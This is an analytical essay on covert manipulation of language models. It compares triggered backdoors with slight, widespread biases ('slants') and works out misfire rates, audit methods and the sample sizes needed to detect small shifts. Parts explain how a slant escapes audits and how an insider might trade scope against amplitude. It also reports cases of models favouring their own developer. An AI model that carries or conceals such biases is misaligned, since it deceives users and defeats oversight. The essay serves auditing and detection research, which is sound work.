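# Slight, widespread bias versus triggered behaviour as covert manipulation of language models

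## Triggered behaviours and statistical slants

Covert manipulation of a language model means altering its training so that its answers serve somebody's interest, without telling the people who rely on them. The better-studied form is the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen signal, then does something it otherwise would not. In another form, which needs no signal, the manipulator shifts many answers slightly in one direction, so that a company, a country or a party comes off a little better across millions of conversations. Whether that slight shift is harder to detect than a backdoor is mostly a question of measurement, which starts with how a model produces an answer.

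### Answers are draws

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice from AI products, found that ChatGPT's recommendations varied between repeats of one query about as much as they differed from those of Google's AI Overview. Setting the randomness to zero does not entirely remove this variation. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, cites experiments in which answers still varied at that setting because of rounding in the arithmetic and quirks of the hardware.

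A model recommends a given brand at some rate, and a single answer is only one sample. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models brand questions, repeating each question eight times. When asked simply to name a brand, a model gave its own most common answer 89% of the time, so about one reply in nine was different.

Training sets these probabilities in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of largely unchecked text from the web. Post-training turns the result into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it on pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference data), or reward it for answers that score well. Each method changes the probabilities of later answers, including answers on subjects that the training data hardly covers.

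Parikh reports an example from three openly documented training pipelines, where the preference-data stage moved the choice between two rival brands by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet a search of one pipeline's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice on those product categories found only three in which the better-rated answer led with the brand that gained. The same stage also raised one model's probability of picking pesto as a sauce from 27% to 67%. Parikh suspects that the AI models that graded the answers passed on their own preferences, but has only partial evidence. Whatever the cause, the shift did not require anyone to try to promote a brand.

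Here, an insider is anyone who can alter this training. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe insiders as employees with legitimate access, from junior engineers to executives, some of whom may have been recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders can plant text on the public web in the hope that it ends up in pre-training, but they have little control over what survives the developer's filters. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it generally requires inside access. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's builder as the manipulator and its users as the targets. Internal security offers no protection in that case, because the builder controls it.

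### Two ways to favour a company

Suppose an insider wants an assistant to favour Company A, which sells accounting software.

In one version, the assistant treats Company A like any other vendor until a message contains a certain code phrase, and then it praises the company lavishly. This is a triggered behaviour, a distinct, recognisable output that training has tied to a specific condition, called the trigger.

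The other version has no trigger phrase. When users ask whether to buy from Company A or from an equally good rival, the untouched model recommends Company A in 50% of comparable answers, and the altered model does so in 52%. A slant is a small shift like this in the probabilities of a model's answers, in one direction and spread over many outputs, none of which is suspicious alone. The direction of a slant is the topic and side that it favours, here Company A over its rival in advice on accounting software. The untouched model might also have given any reply that the slanted model gives, so an investigator could read every transcript and find nothing suspicious.

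A slant can also appear as a shift on a scale, such as a ranking. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models to rank AI companies' products for various tasks and compared the rankings with benchmark results. The models placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than performance would justify. This may well be a by-product of ordinary training. Such a shift is a slant whatever its cause, but it is manipulation only if someone intended it.

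### Scope and amplitude

Two quantities describe a manipulation's effect on a model's output. Scope is the fraction of outputs it affects. Amplitude is the size of the shift within those outputs, in percentage points or scale points. The behaviour triggered by the code phrase has a scope close to zero and an amplitude close to the maximum. The slant toward Company A has an amplitude of two points, and its scope is the share of the assistant's answers that compare accounting software.

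| Case | Scope | Amplitude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Only inputs that contain the trigger | Close to the maximum | Lavish praise after a code phrase |
| Topic-bound strong bias | All answers on one topic | Tens of points | One soft drink dominates answers about drinks |
| Topic-bound slight bias | All answers on one topic | A few points | Company A in 52% of comparisons instead of 50% |
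| Slight bias everywhere | Nearly all answers | A few points or less | A faintly more deferential tone toward authority |

Fixed triggers can work almost perfectly. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular string, and in the best case the model did so every time.

Researchers use the word "trigger" differently when a strong bias is confined to one topic. In one manipulation, Zhang and colleagues made models prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson printers. They class it as having no trigger, because it affects any user who asks about the topic. Das and colleagues would call the topic itself a trigger, since they distinguish triggers made of specific words from triggers based on meaning, such as any prompt about a given politician. Both descriptions are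 defensible. For detection, this kind of bias belongs with the triggered behaviours, with the topic as its trigger, because it is strong enough to recognise once somebody raises the topic.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) built a model with a preference for Fanta. They asked it 50 questions on the preferred subject and 60 on unrelated subjects, and counted how often the keyword appeared in its answers to each set. The model mentioned the drink more often on the relevant questions and at its normal rate on the others.

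A trigger can also fall between a phrase and a topic. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition. They define such a loyalty more generally as a measurable increase in the probability of outputs favouring someone, relative to a baseline and only under the condition. This definition helps connect triggered behaviours to slants because it sets no minimum size for the increase. As far as the probabilities go, an increase of two percentage points would still meet it.

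Some models in public use show slight bias on particular topics. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, in prompts where the user mentioned a possible investment in one AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. Betley and colleagues describe the biases across their tests as often small, and could detect them only by comparing many answers to matched prompts.

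A slight bias everywhere is harder to picture, since most answers, such as a bug fix or a recipe, give the model no chance to favour Company A. General traits such as tone, caution or deference are more natural candidates. But a faint shift everywhere can be a side effect of other manipulations. Talaei and colleagues point out that training a model to have a preference on one topic also slightly changes its probabilities on unrelated prompts, because training cannot confine its effects perfectly.

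A manipulator can trade scope against amplitude and still change the same number of answers. A shift of 40 percentage points on one answer in a thousand changes 40 answers in every 100,000, and so does a shift of 2 points on one answer in fifty. The larger shift leaves most of the model's output clean, but an auditor can expose it with a few questions on the right topic. The smaller shift affects a topic that is twenty times as common, but a few questions on that topic reveal almost nothing.

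### Why the map of secret loyalties is a different map

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) covers a related threat. It calls a model secretly loyal when the model's outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. According to the summary that accompanies Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper sorts cases along two different dimensions, activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to continuous assessment of context by the model. Action breadth ranges from one pre-specified action to whatever actions the model chooses by its own judgment.

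Activation breadth resembles scope, but amplitude has no counterpart on the secret-loyalty map, because action breadth concerns the variety of what the model does, regardless of the size of the shift. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a model that is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but subtly nudges conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions toward Pyongyang's framings. The nudge might change half of those answers or one in fifty. Both cases have the same position on the secret-loyalty map, but on the map of scope and amplitude the first is a strong bias and the second is a slight one, which is far harder to audit.

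*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that loyalty in the full sense involves a goal, so the model must represent the principal's interests, spot opportunities and weigh the risk of discovery. A slant requires only slight shifts in a few probabilities.

### Audits, baselines and tests

An audit is an organised search for behaviour that a model's developer or supplier has not disclosed. The model being audited is called the suspect model. Some auditors can only send prompts and read replies. Others can also see the model's output probabilities, its weights or its training data.

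Lamerton and Roger audited models by prompting them and reading the replies. For each of five techniques, they wrote ten prompts and ran each three times, which gave 30 replies per model at each level of auditor knowledge. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, no technique exposed the loyalty in any model. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed it in 17% of replies. This kind of audit looks for a single incriminating reply, so it cannot detect a slant, which only shows up across many replies. In 30 comparisons of accounting software, the untouched model would recommend Company A 15 times on average, and the slanted model 15.6 times.

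To detect a slant, an auditor must therefore compare the suspect model's rates with a baseline, which can be another model or a standard of neutrality. Talaei and colleagues assume that the auditor has the original model from which the suspect one was derived. Betley and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with itself, changing one detail of a prompt, such as the name of a company. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) applies the same method to answers, checking whether a model gives a higher probability to a statement favouring Boeing over Airbus than to the same statement with the names swapped.

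Recommending Company A 52% of the time is a slant only if the model would or should otherwise have recommended it 50% of the time. Company A might sell the better software, which could justify the higher rate.

The remaining explanation is chance, which a statistical test can assess. A fair coin flipped 100 times lands heads 52 or more times in over a third of attempts, so 52 heads is no reason to suspect the coin. But if 100,000 flips give 52,000 heads, the coin is practically certain to be biased, because the same proportion now rests on far more evidence. In a test, the auditor calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, and concludes that the rates differ if that figure falls below a threshold fixed in advance, often one in twenty. The test can still raise a false alarm on a clean model or miss a slanted one. Even a correct finding that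 two models differ doesn't establish the cause, since two honest training runs on the same data also produce slightly different models.

### Is a slant harder to catch?

A slant's advantage for the manipulator is that it does not have to be limited to the intended occasions. If a triggered behaviour's code phrase turns up by accident, or the model reacts to something that resembles it, the lavish praise appears in front of a stranger who may well report it. With a slant, an extra recommendation of Company A to a user the manipulator never cared about looks like every other recommendation.

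Banerjee and Aarne disagree. They rank systematic ideological bias, such as a general sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, as the least concerning way to subvert a model, and call it "straightforward to detect". The bias shows up consistently, so evaluators can find it by prompting the model repeatedly on politically sensitive topics, whereas a backdoor can stay dormant throughout an evaluation.

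This is a good argument about scope, but it hardly addresses amplitude. Repeated prompting quickly exposes a large bias, but not a two-point shift. The argument also assumes that evaluators know which topics to try. Talaei and colleagues argue that no detection method can reliably surface a hidden preference unless the topic is known. In their own tests, though, an automated auditing agent that was told to look for preferences, but not which one, identified the Fanta bias in 33% of its sessions before they applied their detection method. But that preference was strong enough for a single conversation to reveal it.

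An auditor has many chances to observe a slight, widespread bias, but each answer provides very little evidence of it. Whether the auditor can detect the bias depends on how many answers they can collect and whether they know what to count.

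## Whether a slant avoids the misfires of a trigger

Anyone who plants a triggered behaviour wants it to appear on the intended occasions and nowhere else. Two standard measures describe how close it comes:

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

precision = hits ÷ (hits + misfires)

A hit is an intended occasion on which the behaviour fires, and a miss is one on which it does not. A misfire is a firing where the trigger is absent. Recall is the share of intended occasions on which the behaviour fires, and precision is the share of all firings that happen on intended occasions. The manipulator loses some influence through misses, but misfires can expose the whole scheme.

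### Rare occasions and poor precision

Suppose the insider wants the model to praise Company A lavishly only to finance directors who are about to choose a supplier, and 1 conversation in 100,000 is of that kind. Suppose also that the model gives the praise in 70% of those conversations and, by mistake, in 1 in 10,000 of all the others. It then behaves normally in 99.99% of the conversations the insider didn't mean to target.

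A trigger with these rates has low precision. In a million conversations, the 10 of the intended kind yield 7 hits, and the remaining 999,990 yield about 100 misfires. Precision is 7 ÷ 107, or about 6.5%, so roughly 14 of every 15 firings reach the wrong person. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

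In general, if b is the share of conversations that are intended occasions, r is the recall and m is the misfire rate everywhere else, then

precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)m)

Better recall barely improves precision, which rises only to 9% in the example even at 100% recall. Precision depends mainly on how m compares with br, which here is 7 in a million.

| Misfire rate | Misfires per million conversations | Precision |
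|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 88% |

The manipulator can also improve precision by targeting more conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were a target, the original misfire rate would give about 700 hits for every 100 misfires. But the behaviour would appear far more often, and an auditor would be much more likely to come across it.

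### What a single misfire gives away

A single reply is stronger evidence of tampering the more likely an altered model is to produce it than an untouched one. Suppose an untouched model lavishly praises Company A once in ten million conversations, and the altered model does so about once in ten thousand. One such reply then multiplies the odds of tampering by about 1,000. An investigator who had put those odds at 1 to 1,000 would now think tampering about as likely as not.

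The same calculation gives a very different result for the slant that raises Company A's share of recommendations from 50% to 52%. Each recommendation of Company A multiplies the odds of tampering by 52/50, or 1.04, and each recommendation of the rival multiplies them by 48/50, or 0.96.

A misfire is also likely to be repeatable. If it happened because something in the conversation resembled the trigger, an investigator who sends the same text again will probably see the behaviour again. They can then cut the text down piece by piece to find what sets it off.

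A misfire exposes a trigger only if somebody notices it, and most people who get an odd plug for accounting software will probably ignore it. If a trigger misfires once in 10,000 conversations and one in a hundred of the people affected reports it, a million conversations produce one report. A service with ten million conversations a day would still receive ten reports daily. The output must also be strange enough to stand out, since untampered models sometimes give partisan-looking replies too.

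### How well triggers keep to their boundaries

The misfire rate in the example is invented, so the argument depends on how often real models misfire. Lamerton and Roger's politician-favouring models had a recall of about 70% and seldom misfired. They avoided misfiring in 97.5 to 98.5% of near-misses, which were conversations that resembled the intended ones but lacked the triggering condition. That figure fell to 78% for a model trained without counterexamples.

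Each of these percentages comes from 200 conversations, so 98.5% means three misfires. An AI judge counted the misfires, and all its errors in a check against human labels were false detections of loyalty. The true misfire rates may therefore be a little lower.

The resulting 2% or so can't be used as m in the formula, because it applies only to near-misses, which are the hardest cases and may be very rare in ordinary traffic. Precision therefore depends on what people talk about as well as on the model. If 1 conversation in 200 is a near-miss and 2% of those misfire, the overall misfire rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the example. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 is a near-miss, and nothing else sets the behaviour off, a million conversations contain 2 misfires and 7 hits, so precision is 78%. At the misfire rate of the model without counterexamples, precision would be about 25%.

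*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that planted behaviours misfired on about 0.1% to 1% of 5,000 general-purpose queries and fired on more than 94% of queries containing the trigger. Even 0.1% is ten times the rate in the example. With misfires at 0.1%, if intended occasions made up 1 conversation in 100,000, about 1% of firings would be intended.

A trigger can misfire partly because a model learns it from examples, and what the model learns may not match the exact string. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, call such triggers "fuzzy". They tested models from three families whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a string of five tokens, by feeding them random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. One vertical bar was enough, and that character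 is common in tables and computer code. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model fired often when it received three or more of the tokens, while the Phi models were more resistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a manipulator would have to test a trigger to know whether the model responds only to the exact string.

More recent measurements show that a trigger can tolerate missing tokens but not a change of order. In *BadEngram* (2026), the full trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens alone worked about 80% of the time, but the same tokens in reverse or shuffled order worked only about 0.1% of the time.

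Behaviour tied to a context can also appear outside it when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety technique that teaches a model to associate unsafe behaviour with a context marked by an invented word. The technique is meant to confine bad behaviour learned later in training to that context. Without the word, the model still gave risky advice on 21% of test questions, against 49% for a comparison model. Prompts that resembled those from training brought back more of the bad behaviour, even without the word.

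Inputs that resemble a trigger may also leave traces inside the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted behaviour for users who talk obsessively about Harry Potter. Its internal activity was also abnormal when users discussed Harry Potter calmly, and when they obsessed over another fictional franchise. The test did not generate any replies, so these were not misfires, but they suggest that the model does not sharply separate the trigger condition from similar ones internally.

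*TARE* (2026) provides good evidence against the claim that planted triggers always misfire. Its poisoned model responded to the trigger every time, with one of 1,000 planted sequences of eight random tokens. The experimenters then searched 300,000 samples drawn without the trigger and found none of these sequences. A single match would have been conclusive evidence of a misfire, because chance would essentially never produce one. The result is still compatible with a true misfire rate of up to about 1 in 100,000. The samples were also free continuations of a few random tokens, so they didn't test inputs deliberately made to resemble the trigger.

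A trigger can misfire even when it is a fixed phrase. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model to react to one odd sentence, it misfired on as many as 21% of other inputs partway through training, and on 1% at the end.

Almost nobody types a meaningless string, which makes it a precise trigger but also one of little use for influencing strangers' purchases. Unless the manipulator can get the string into strangers' conversations some other way, they need a condition that strangers will ordinarily meet. Such a condition has to concern meaning, such as what the user wants or believes, and other conversations will come close to meeting it, so the trigger may misfire. That is why giving up the trigger looks attractive for this kind of manipulation.

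### What training produces when the aim is a bias

A slant doesn't need a trigger, but somebody still has to train it into the model. Das and colleagues ran over 1,000 evaluations of deliberately biased models, mainly versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model released by Meta in 2023. The aim was to make its answers more positive or more negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another AI model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the untouched model scored 0.13 on all three topics. Three of the methods used the topic itself as the trigger, which makes them the closest to a topic-bound bias. Their scores varied a great deal:

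| Topic | Untouched model | Scores when the aim was positive | Scores when the aim was negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.52 |
| Joe Biden | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.58 |

Negative bias was much easier to produce than positive bias. The best positive result by any method was 0.10, only 0.03 below the untouched model. Several attempts at a positive bias made the answers more negative, and a few attempts at a negative bias made them slightly less negative.

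Das and colleagues give two explanations. The untouched model was already quite positive, so there was little room to make it more so. They also found that, on all three topics, the untouched model predicted the positive training answers less well than the negative ones, which suggests that the positive answers were harder to learn.

The scale probably exaggerates the contrast. Its lowest score means an answer contains no negativity, so neutral and glowing answers can both score near zero. Counting how often a model mentions or recommends something could detect a favourable shift that this scale would miss. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues did count mentions, and they succeeded in making models favour the United Kingdom or turkeys. Talaei and colleagues also built a model that favours Fanta. The result from Das and colleagues is better read as a finding about tone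 than as a general rule that models are hard to bias in favour of something. Still, if criticism is easier to train than praise, an auditor looking for a slant toward Company A should also check how the model talks about the company's rivals.

The results also varied by topic. With one method and one form of training data, the negativity scores were 0.20 to 0.25 for abortion, 0.39 to 0.45 for Biden and 0.47 to 0.51 for OpenAI. The highest score, 0.61 for Biden, came from a model that the training had badly damaged. Its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge fell from 46% to 21%, which is worse than guessing among four options, and anyone running a routine check would notice the drop. The method with the steadiest results reached as much as 0.53 on the same topic with no loss of accuracy, so biasing a model does not have to damage it.

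Draganov and colleagues likewise found that success varied with the favoured subject and the kind of training. Success also depends on the model. A model can pick up a preference from another model's output even when that output consists only of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested the ordinary form of this effect on four models, using nine favourite animals, and saw a meaningful shift in only one model. More complex attitudes, such as the view that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer.

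Morgulis and Hewitt introduced a stronger variant that worked in all four models, including for complex statements. The models still assigned those statements fairly low probabilities, so the change would rarely have appeared in their output. In that respect it was more like a slant than a triggered behaviour, although the experimenters had wanted the strongest effect they could get.

### Where a slant has a boundary

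The case for the slant rests on the idea that it cannot spread to answers it was not meant to affect. For a bias that affects nearly all of a model's answers, this is true more or less by definition, because every answer is an intended target.

The slant toward Company A is different, because it is supposed to affect only advice on accounting software. Training often spreads a bias beyond its intended topic. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, and they passed content moderation. The researchers compared the trained models' answers on other subjects with the original model's.

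The right-leaning version moved right on most subjects and the left-leaning version moved left, by averages of 0.19 and 0.17 on the judging model's scale. The shift extended to criminal justice, the environment, and even holiday planning and food. It barely affected control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, so the training had not simply changed the model's answers at random. A version trained on supposedly balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original, so someone trying to teach economics without a slant would still have produced one.

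Some of the leakage was obvious. When Graham and colleagues asked open questions inviting opinions on various groups of people, the version with right-leaning economics gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, while the original gave none. An extreme answer about an ethnic group, from a model that somebody meant to bias only on economics, is effectively a misfire. A user could recognise it from one reply, and it would draw attention to a manipulation whose main strength was that no single reply looked suspicious.

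It is less clear how far this carries over to other cases. On Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google, the average shifts were only 0.04 and 0.09. When the experimenters mixed in an equal amount of generic training data, the left-leaning version kept about half of its shift and remained measurably biased in all ten ideological categories, while the right-leaning version remained so in two. Diluting the data therefore only partly contained the leak, and how much it did so depended on the direction of the bias. These biases were also strong on the topic they were trained on. A bias of two percentage points would presumably leak less in absolute terms and might never produce an outburst, but that is a guess.

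When a trained bias spreads to other topics, the direction it takes can be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models, one trained to support coastal sports teams and the other southern ones. Their political answers were expected to become more liberal and more conservative, respectively. Both models occasionally gave radical answers, but on most questions their answers changed in similar ways, without a clear lean to either side. A manipulator who trained these models would have caused political side effects without knowing in advance what they would be.

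Leakage between topics also happens in training unrelated to manipulation. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained a model on one topic at a time to match the spread of people's answers to survey questions, then tested it on the other topics. In all but one combination of topics, the model moved closer to the human answers on subjects it had not trained on. The paper attributes this to overlap between topics, as when a question about religion touches on politics or gender. Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning how varied people's answers are in general, which is not the same as a change of opinion on each subject.

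Narrow effects may be harder to train than broad ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example and found that training produces the broad version of the behaviour by default. If biases work the same way, a slant confined to accounting software would take more effort to train than one that spreads to other software and other purchases.

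The same precision calculation applies to such a slant. If comparisons of accounting software make up one answer in fifty, a 2-point slant changes 40 answers in every 100,000. If the same training also shifts the other 98,000 answers by just 0.2 points in some related respect, such as a preference for large, established suppliers, it changes another 196. Only 17% of the changed answers are then ones the manipulator wanted, so by this measure the slant does little better than the code-phrase manipulation did.

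Each of the trigger's 100 misfires is recognisably odd, while the slant's 196 stray answers look ordinary. But the stray answers can still help an auditor detect the manipulation, because they spread the evidence over many more topics. An auditor who would never think to ask about accounting software might notice that answers on another topic have shifted.

### Getting the strength right

A manipulator also needs to control the size of a slant, and current evidence suggests that this is difficult. If a slant comes out at 12 points instead of 2, an auditor needs far fewer answers to detect it. If it comes out at zero, the manipulator has taken a risk and gained nothing. A triggered behaviour mostly avoids this problem. If a code phrase works 90% of the time instead of the intended 70%, each firing is no more conspicuous than it would have been at 70%.

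In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same 25,800 number sequences, which came from a model that preferred cats. The resulting model named the cat as its favourite animal either 3% or 87% of the time, depending on the training settings. Transfer was also stronger for some preferences than for others.

The bias does not always grow steadily with the amount of biased data. With one method tested by Das and colleagues, negativity about OpenAI stayed between 0.14 and 0.17 at three levels of biased data, then jumped to 0.58 at the fourth. Someone aiming for a small increase could have seen almost no effect at the first three levels and then far overshot at the fourth.

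Testing the bias on a smaller model first may not help. The safety technique of O'Brien and colleagues gave good results on a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. The technique was meant to confine a behaviour, which is not quite the same as setting the strength of a bias, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a training method will have the same effect at another size.

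Ordinary training also causes shifts, such as the unplanned brand preferences that Parikh traced to preference data. If such training follows the manipulator's work, it could mask a two-point slant or make it much larger.

To confirm that a slant is 2 points and not 5 or zero, the manipulator also has to compare many answers from the altered model with many from an untouched one, much as an auditor would. This is easier for the manipulator, who knows which topic to test and probably has the right baseline. But the form of the question can mislead them too. Feng and colleagues found that many models answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet still brought up the preferred animal in answers to everyday requests. A manipulator who relied on the direct question would have concluded that the training had failed, and might have made the bias stronger.

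These results don't rule out a precise slant. Feng and colleagues also obtained strengths between the two extremes, so the effect is not all or nothing. They were looking for strong effects, and for each configuration they reported the version of the model that showed the preference most strongly. Their results therefore don't show how hard it would be to produce a chosen slant of, say, two points. An insider who could train and measure a model many times might get close, but one who had a single chance to alter a large training run, with other people's changes still to come, would have little idea how strong the slant in the released model would be.

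## How many samples reveal a slight shift

Suppose an auditor already suspects that a model favours Company A in advice on accounting software, and has the untouched model for comparison. The only remaining difficulty is sampling noise, the random variation that comes from seeing only some of a model's possible answers. The auditor needs to know how many answers to collect to distinguish a rise from 50% to 52% in answers favouring Company A from this noise.

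### From sampling noise to sample size

If the auditor collects n recommendations from each model, Company A's share will differ a little between the two sets even if the models are identical. The typical size of this accidental gap is the standard error:

standard error = √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the rate at which the models recommend Company A, or the midpoint if their rates differ. The product p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable a single answer is. It is largest at 50% and close to zero when a model almost always gives the same answer. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both models' rates. With 1,000 answers from each model, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so sampling noise could easily hide a 2-point slant.

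At the usual false-alarm rate (α) of 5%, the auditor reports a difference only if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. The general symbol for this threshold is z_α/2.

The auditor must also choose the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real slant. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time. For the gap to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger. This 0.84 is z_β, where β is the probability of missing the slant. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023), an encyclopedia article on the experiments that web companies run on their users, describes 80% as a common target.

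The true shift, written δ, therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of answers needed from each model:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z_α/2 + z_β)² ÷ δ²

For the rise from 50% to 52%, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.85 ÷ 0.02², or about 9,800 answers per model.

| Shift from 50% | Answers per model at 80% power | Answers per model at 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 650 |
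| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 16,200 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 65,000 |
| 0.1 point | 3.9 million | 6.5 million |

Noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so halving the shift quadruples the work.

Because the auditor knows which company to suspect, they can test for a shift in one direction only, which cuts the number of answers needed from 9,800 to about 7,700. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports a similar reduction for harmful outputs. Detecting a fall in their rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model with a two-sided test and 3,679 with a one-sided test. If the auditor has already sampled the baseline enough to know its rate almost exactly, they need only half as many answers from the suspect model, or 4,900 with a two-sided test.

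The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest shift that the test detects with the chosen power and number of answers. Many evaluations can detect only large shifts. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that operate computers disclose private information, reports a minimum detectable effect of 11.7 points for its main study of 117 cases and 17.2 points for a smaller study of 50. Several published audits of brand recommendations repeated each query five times. With five repetitions, according to *The Dice Roll Method*, a comparison on a single query has a power of only 15% to 23%, even for a difference that statisticians would call large.

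Larger tests can also miss small differences. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-analysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant after correcting for 36 comparisons. A slant test with 14,042 answers per model would have a minimum detectable effect of 1.7 points around a rate of 50%.

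The probability of detection falls gradually as a slant shrinks, so a manipulator who stays just below the minimum detectable effect can still be caught. With 9,800 answers per model, an auditor would detect a 1-point slant 29% of the time.

### Why a recognisable behaviour needs far fewer

An auditor looking for lavish praise of Company A needs only one clear example, not an estimate of how often it occurs. If the behaviour appears in a fraction r of answers, the probability that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − r)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, a result known as the rule of three. Kaur gives the exact figures as 299 prompts for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

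An auditor needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a recognisable behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of them. Detecting a slant of 0.1 percentage points around 50% with the same probability takes 6.5 million answers from each model. The first number grows as 1/r, where r is the behaviour's rate, and the second as 1/δ², where δ is the size of the slant, so a tenfold reduction multiplies the answers needed by 10 for the behaviour and by 100 for the slant. This faster growth is the main advantage of a slant over a triggered behaviour.

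Both rules follow from a more general one. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) explains that the number of samples needed to tell two probability distributions apart depends, up to a constant factor, on their Hellinger divergence. Calculating it means taking the square root of each outcome's probability under both distributions, squaring the differences and adding them up. The larger the divergence, the fewer samples are needed. For a behaviour that goes from never happening to happening at rate r, the divergence is about r. For an outcome whose probability goes from p to p + δ, it is about δ² ÷ (4p(1 − p)), which equals δ² when p is 50%.

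The number of answers needed to detect a shift of a given size depends on how often the untouched model already produces the outcome. Detecting a rise from 50% to 50.1% at 80% power takes 3.9 million answers per model, while detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 160,000. If the untouched model never produces the outcome and the auditor knows this, 3,000 answers from the suspect model are enough to detect a rate of 0.1%.

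Counting a rare outcome, such as mentions of Company A in answers where nobody asked about software, helps an auditor only if that outcome rises by as many percentage points as the common one, and it may not. A rise from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds of a recommendation by 1.083. If the training multiplies the odds of a rare mention by the same factor, a rate of 1% rises only to 1.08%, and detecting that takes about 240,000 answers per model. For a slant of this kind, an auditor needs the fewest answers when testing a choice on which the untouched model is evenly divided.

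The rule of three also works only if the auditor, or the software that scores the answers, recognises the behaviour. Kaur points out that the rate always depends on the scoring rule, since a stricter judge flags more answers. Medical researchers face the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no reported side effects to ask how thorough the search for them was before applying the rule of three.

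The other condition is that the auditor samples where the behaviour occurs. If a model reacts only to a code phrase, a million prompts without the phrase may not reveal the behaviour. Not finding a behaviour in one set of prompts does not limit how often it could appear in another, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, so the comparison does not show how well the test prompts represent deliberate attacks.

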